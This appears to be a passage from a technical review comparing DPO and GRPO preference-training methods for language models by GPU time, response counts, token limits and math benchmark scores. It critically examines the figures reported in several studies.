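In mathematics, drawing more responses helps largely because it produces more groups with both correct and incorrect responses. These images receive graded scores, so nearly every prompt is usable even with two samples. DPO therefore loses few prompts because it can't form a pair, and GRPO gains little from a larger group beyond a less noisy estimate. The small improvement from four images to sixteen fits this account, but it doesn't show that a large group would help as little on hard mathematics.

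Janus-Pro also uses the same number of tokens for every image, so generating the same number of images means generating the same number of tokens, which is not true of text responses. GRPO doesn't have to wait for one very long response, and neither method can raise its reward by making its outputs longer.

The image results are most relevant to instruction following, where a reward model also gives graded scores and DPO also pairs the best response with the worst. In both settings, DPO did better on some tests and GRPO on others at similar sample counts. But the DPO that beat GRPO on in-domain image tests was offline, using only samples from the starting model. On text, offline DPO did far worse than GRPO, and the version that competed with GRPO used samples from the current model. Tong and colleagues trained for only about one pass, which may have left less time for the starting model's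 images to become outdated. Their results give no reason to expect offline DPO to match GRPO over the dozens of passes in the instruction runs, or on long mathematical reasoning.

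## What do comparisons by GPU time show?

In published comparisons, offline DPO takes a small fraction of GRPO's GPU time and sometimes also scores higher. But these comparisons don't give the two methods equal time. In the comparison where DPO does best, the two methods seem to have generated similar numbers of responses, and GRPO took twelve times as long mainly because it used the GPU less efficiently. Steps taken to limit GRPO's compute probably also lowered its score.

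### A short GRPO run followed by DPO

Verma and Ravindran tested a method that uses GRPO only to prepare data for DPO. A model first trains briefly with GRPO, using groups of two responses, and is then frozen. The frozen model generates eight responses to each of 1,500 problems from the MATH training set, and a program marks each response correct or incorrect. Each problem with both correct and incorrect responses supplies one pair, with one response chosen at random from each kind. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on these pairs with DPO for three passes. The final model never trains with GRPO, so the GRPO run can help it only through the pairs.

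They compared this method with plain DPO, which skips the GRPO run, and with 1,000 updates of GRPO alone. Every run used one A100 GPU and LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model and leaves its original parameters unchanged.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 49.1% of MATH-500. GRPO alone raised this to 51.6% in 26.6 GPU-hours with groups of two, and to 53.2% in 52.2 GPU-hours with groups of four. Plain DPO reached 56.2% in 2.2 GPU-hours, and the combined method reached 62.4% in 3.8 GPU-hours.

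The differences were much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 45.8%. GRPO reached 46.1% in 27.2 GPU-hours with groups of two, and 47.5% in 54.2 GPU-hours with groups of four. The table shows the results of plain DPO and the combined method for each length of GRPO run.

| GRPO updates before DPO | 0 | 150 | 300 | 500 | 700 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 56.2 | 62.4 | 59.2 | 58.5 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
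| Qwen, GPU-hours | 2.2 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 10.4 | 14.5 | 20.8 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 47.1 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 47.9 |
| Llama, GPU-hours | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 11.4 | 16.8 | 21.8 |

All the Llama scores, including the untrained model's, are within 3.6 points of one another. A score near 50% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the order of the methods on Llama is uncertain. Llama scored slightly lower with the 150 updates that worked best for Qwen than with plain DPO. On GSM8K, no method changed either model's score by much more than a point.

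### More informative pairs?

Running GRPO first did not make more problems usable for DPO. For Qwen, pairability was 47.2% (708 pairs) without the GRPO run and 46.1% (691 pairs) after 150 updates.

Verma and Ravindran argue that the pairs became more informative, citing the share of usable problems that the model solved three, four or five times out of eight, where its success was least certain. That share rose from 33.9% to 36.3%, or by about eleven problems, which seems too small a change to explain a gain of 6.2 points. After 700 updates the share was the second highest, yet DPO scored only 0.2 points more than it did without a GRPO run. They report a correlation of 0.37 between this share and the final score, but with six run lengths a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The GRPO run may well have improved the pairs, but these measurements don't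 explain how.

The paper's explanation for Llama is more concrete. Before any GRPO training, the checking program could not read the answer in about 30% of the model's responses. Some of these contained correct reasoning, which DPO then trained the model to reject. GRPO trained the model to give its answers in a format the program could read, which made the labels more reliable.

The share of problems that yielded a pair also depended on their difficulty, which MATH rates from level 1 to level 5. With levels 3 to 5, only 26% of problems yielded a pair, largely because all eight responses were incorrect on 66% of the level-5 problems. With levels 2 to 4, the share was 47%. The 12,000 responses therefore produced 708 pairs instead of 396, and the number of responses generated per pair fell from 30 to 17.

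These figures are hard to reconcile, however. Qwen solved 48% of the level-3 problems and 32% of the level-4 problems on all eight attempts. Level 2 should be easier, so the share for levels 2 to 4 combined should be at least 32%, but the paper reports 19%. It also reports the same average success rate, 40.3%, for the two sets. Something besides difficulty may have changed between the measurements, possibly the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are. Raising it from 0.8 to 1.3 had a similar effect, increasing pairability from 23% to 47%.

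### Similar numbers of responses, very different hours

In Verma and Ravindran's comparison, GRPO with groups of two took 12 times as much GPU time as plain DPO, and GRPO with groups of four took 24 times as much. By this measure, their statement that they compared the methods under "similar compute budgets" is wrong. The methods were much closer in number of responses.

DPO's pools required 1,500 × 8 = 12,000 responses. The paper gives no total for GRPO, but its settings allow an estimate. GRPO training used Hugging Face's TRL library on one GPU, with a batch size of four and four batches per update. TRL counts batch size in responses, so each update used 16. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* multiplies the same two settings, set there to 4 and 128, to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's 512 responses per update. The documentation of Swift, another training library, also measures GRPO's batch size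 in responses. Over 1,000 updates, GRPO would therefore have used 16,000 responses, a third more than DPO's pools.

This estimate conflicts with the paper's statement that moving from groups of two to groups of four doubled the responses per update, which would not happen if the batch stayed at 16 responses. Perhaps the run with groups of four also used a larger batch, which would explain why it took twice as long. If the batch size instead counted prompts, GRPO with groups of two generated 32,000 responses. That would still be only 2.7 times as many as DPO generated, although GRPO used 12 times the GPU time.

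The combined method's total number of responses was also close to GRPO's. With 150 updates, it generated about 2,400 responses during GRPO and 12,000 for the pools, or 14,400 in all, in a seventh of GRPO's time. Longer responses can't explain GRPO's extra hours either. On the Qwen problems, GRPO's responses could have up to 384 tokens and DPO's up to 512, so GRPO's 16,000 responses and DPO's 12,000 have the same upper limit of 6.1 million tokens.

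By the usual approximations, GRPO needed only about three times as many FLOPs as DPO. The remaining factor of four in GPU time presumably comes from inefficient online generation. GRPO generated only a small batch between updates, and each update took about 96 seconds.

The GPU-hours are approximate, and one comparison among them looks wrong. The combined method with 1,000 updates includes a complete GRPO run with groups of two, plus pool generation and DPO training. Yet it took 20.8 GPU-hours on Qwen, less than the 26.6 for GRPO alone. At the speed of the GRPO-only run, 150 updates would take 4.0 GPU-hours. The combined method with 150 updates would then need about 6.2 GPU-hours instead of 3.8, which is still less than a quarter of GRPO's time.

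### How slow generation can lower GRPO's score

When each GRPO response takes a lot of GPU time, researchers have a reason to use shorter responses and smaller groups. Verma and Ravindran cut GRPO's responses off at 384 tokens to keep each step manageable, and they did not try groups larger than four because of the time required. They allowed each response in DPO's pools up to 512 tokens on Qwen and 896 on Llama.

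Suppose a model would solve a problem 40% of the time without such a limit, but half of its correct solutions need more than 384 tokens. The program marks the unfinished solutions as incorrect, so the measured success rate falls to 20%, and the chance that a pair of responses is mixed falls from 48% to 32%. In a quarter of the mixed pairs, the response marked incorrect is a sound solution that was cut off, and GRPO lowers its probability. The model therefore learns to write shorter solutions, even where a longer one would be more reliable.

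Matching the number of responses can hide a difference in token limits. For Llama, eight responses could contain up to 7,168 tokens in a DPO pool but only 3,072 under GRPO's limit. Researchers should report the token limit for each stage and the share of responses that reached it.

Verma and Ravindran think the 384-token limit probably contributed to GRPO's poor result, and leave a test with longer responses to future work. Of the Llama responses without a readable answer, about 52% had been cut off mid-reasoning. But the limit may not fully explain the result. Llama had a larger difference in limits and more truncation than Qwen, yet plain DPO led GRPO with groups of two by only 1.0 point on Llama, compared with 4.6 on Qwen. Some of DPO's own responses were also cut off. In the paper's example pair for 150 updates, the rejected response stops before its final answer.

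GRPO also sampled at a temperature of 0.8, while DPO's pools used 1.3. At 0.8, only 23% of pools of eight were mixed before training. Two responses drawn from a mixed pool of eight differ in correctness at most 57% of the time, so at most about 13% of GRPO's groups of two were mixed at the start. An update with eight such groups would contain about one usable pair, or about 1,000 pairs over 1,000 updates if this share did not change. DPO had 708 usable pairs and trained on each of them three times. Counting repeats, GRPO probably trained on fewer comparisons than DPO, even though it generated more responses.

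Verma and Ravindran tried several choices for DPO's data, including the temperature and the difficulty of the problems, but the only GRPO setting they report varying was the group size. DPO's learning rate was five times GRPO's, and nobody knows whether GRPO would have done better with a higher one. They acknowledge that larger groups, longer responses and other tuning might narrow the gap, and results from other work suggest that these changes would. In Verma and Ravindran's experiments, GRPO with groups of two added 0.3 points to Llama's score. Lanchantin and colleagues trained the same model on far more problems, and GRPO added 10.7 points on the same benchmark.

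Equal GPU-hours would not have made this a fairer test of the losses. In 3.8 GPU-hours, GRPO with groups of two could have made about 143 updates and generated 2,300 responses, a sixth as many as the combined method generated. A comparison at equal GPU-hours would be useful mainly to someone with the same GPU and software.

The fixed length of the GRPO run also makes GRPO seem to need a lot of GPU time. On the training problems, the model's success rate rose by 2.5 points in the first 150 updates and by only 1.8 in the next 850, so most of the 26.6 GPU-hours went into updates that brought little improvement. The paper did not test GRPO's intermediate checkpoints, so readers can't see how much of its final score it had reached after four GPU-hours.

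### The cost of picking the best run

The 3.8 GPU-hours for the combined method cover only one of five run lengths. Verma and Ravindran trained Qwen at all five lengths and highlighted the one that scored highest on MATH-500, which they also used to compare methods. This choice makes the 62.4% score somewhat optimistic. The five runs took 56.5 GPU-hours in total, more than GRPO with groups of four. Someone could save checkpoints from one GRPO run and build all five datasets from them, but based on the paper's times, this would still take about 30 GPU-hours.

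*Is it RL or Data?* reports the GPU time for selected runs separately from the time spent searching for a configuration. On its set of mixed difficulty, the selected run of rejection-sampling fine-tuning took 7.0 GPU-hours, and the GRPO run took almost four times as long, at 27.1. The eight fine-tuning configurations that were tried but not selected took another 22.1 GPU-hours, while GRPO had no such search. Fine-tuning therefore took 29.1 GPU-hours in total, slightly more than GRPO, not counting the time to generate the sampled responses that its runs shared.

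### A comparison of post-training algorithms

Li reports GPU time for a much wider range of methods. The software implements 51 post-training algorithms, and the main comparison covers eight of them. All runs used Qwen2.5 models, GSM8K problems and the same learning-rate schedule, with three passes over the data and eight prompts per update. GRPO sampled four responses per prompt, while DPO used pairs of responses the model had generated in advance.

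In a comparison with unmatched budgets, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 26.8 points on GSM8K from 2.8 GPU-hours of GRPO and 17.9 points from 0.33 GPU-hours of DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions gained 23.2 points in 0.23 GPU-hours. GRPO gained 3.6 points more than supervised fine-tuning but used about twelve times as much GPU time.

On the model with 0.5 billion parameters, DPO gained 14.4 points in 0.07 GPU-hours, whereas GRPO gained 12.9 points in 6.1 GPU-hours, about 90 times as many. Li's figure of 46 times, for GRPO against the offline methods, is lower because it compares elapsed time, and GRPO used two GPUs while DPO used one. GRPO also took more than twice as long on this model as on the one three times its size. Long or rambling responses from the smaller model could be the reason, but the paper gives no explanation.

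The study lists GPU time for DPO training but not for generating DPO's pairs, so the true gap is smaller than these ratios suggest. For example, if generating the pairs took as long as training, the ratio at 1.5 billion parameters would fall from 8.5 to about 4.

Li reports 0.10 GPU-hours per point gained for GRPO and 0.018 for DPO at 1.5 billion parameters. This measure favours short runs because a model usually gains its first points fastest. It also does not show whether DPO could have closed the nine-point gap with another 2.5 GPU-hours, perhaps by sampling new pairs from the improved model.

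A separate test of 20 DPO variants included one called "Online DPO", which scored 48.4%, slightly below ordinary DPO's 49.8%. But all 20 variants took between 14 and 27 minutes on one GPU, about as long as the offline methods. This variant therefore probably did not generate new responses during training, so its score is weak evidence about online DPO.

The ranking of methods changed with model size. GRPO trailed DPO at 0.5 billion parameters and led every other method at 1.5 billion. SimPO, a version of DPO that uses length-normalised probabilities and no reference model, was the worst offline method on the smaller models but the best method at 7 billion. Li calls this a complete inversion. This result provides no evidence about GRPO, which Li did not train at 3 or 7 billion parameters because each run needed two GPUs.

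Even for the offline methods, much of the inversion came from formatting. When answers had to follow a strict format, SimPO scored 85.8% and DPO 83.9%. When other formats were accepted, DPO led with 85.0% and SimPO came fourth of five with 81.0%. The amount of training may also have differed between the two model sizes. A DPO run took 13 minutes on the 3-billion-parameter model and about six hours on the 7-billion one, far more than the difference in size would explain.

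The two studies also had conflicting results for losses that learn from the same kind of pairs. Li found that Identity Preference Optimization beat DPO by 3.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters. When Verma and Ravindran used it instead of DPO after 300 GRPO updates, their score fell from 59.2% to 53.2%. A ranking of losses from one set-up therefore may not hold in another, even when generation budgets don't differ.

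### Iterative DPO and longer runs

DPO can use more GPU time productively if it generates new pairs as the model improves. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, trained a model in six rounds. In each round, the current model answered mathematics problems, a program checked the answers, and DPO trained the model on pairs of correct and incorrect responses. The responses therefore came from a fairly recent version of the model, and the GPU could still generate many of them at once.

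The paper reports results similar to those of models trained by reinforcement learning, with much less compute. It gives the time on a single GPU as two days in one place and about three in another, or 48 to 72 GPU-hours. That is at least 20 times as long as plain DPO took on Qwen in the study by Verma and Ravindran, so DPO can take much longer than a few hours.

The claim that iterative DPO needs less compute rests on weak comparisons. The models trained by reinforcement learning came from other groups, which used different hardware, and the paper gives no training time for the one trained with GRPO. Responses could have up to 2,048 tokens, far more than in the other two studies. These results show that iterative DPO can produce a strong model on one GPU, but not how much GPU time GRPO would have needed to match it.

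*Aletheia* (2026), which trains models to judge code, gave DPO an even larger supply of responses, sampling 100 per prompt to build the preference pairs. DPO rivalled online GRPO on the larger models.

Longer runs might favour GRPO. Tu and colleagues concede that DPO lacks the sustained improvement that reinforcement learning shows in long training. If so, DPO could lead after a few GPU-hours and fall behind after a few hundred. There seems to be no published study that plots both methods' performance against GPU-hours for long enough to show whether this happens.

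The timing rules in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) would suit a comparison of DPO and GRPO by GPU time. The paper compared GRPO with a method that learns from a teacher's corrections, and gave both the same total time on the same eight GPUs for all generation and training. Timing for GRPO started before the model generated its first response, and training stopped after the update in progress when time ran out. For DPO, timing would have to start before the model generated the first candidate for a pair.

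The table lists the budgets, length limits and results. The GRPO response counts are estimates based on the batch size, taken as a number of responses and doubled for groups of four.

| Study and method | Responses generated | GPU-hours | Token limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verma and Ravindran, Qwen 7B** | | | | **MATH-500** |
| DPO | 12,000 | 2.2 | 512 | 56.2% |
| 150 GRPO updates, then DPO | about 14,400 | 3.8 | 384, then 512 | 62.4% |
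| GRPO, G = 2 | about 16,000 | 26.6 | 384 | 51.6% |
| GRPO, G = 4 | about 32,000 | 52.2 | 384 | 53.2% |
| **Verma and Ravindran, Llama 8B** | | | | **MATH-500** |
| DPO | 12,000 | 2.6 | 896 | 47.1% |
| 500 GRPO updates, then DPO | about 20,000 | 11.4 | 384, then 896 | 49.4% |
| GRPO, G = 2 | about 16,000 | 27.2 | 384 | 46.1% |
| GRPO, G = 4 | about 32,000 | 54.2 | 384 | 47.5% |
| **Li, Qwen 0.5B** | | | | **GSM8K** |
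| DPO | not reported | 0.07, training only | 512 | 34.0% |
| GRPO | 4 per prompt at each visit | 6.1 | 512 | 32.5% |
| **Li, Qwen 1.5B** | | | | **GSM8K** |
| DPO | not reported | 0.33, training only | 512 | 49.1% |
| GRPO | 4 per prompt at each visit | 2.8 | 512 | 58.0% |
| **Tu and colleagues** | | | | **Mathematics benchmarks** |
| Iterative DPO, six rounds | not reported | 48 to 72 | 2,048 | similar to other groups' reinforcement-learning models |
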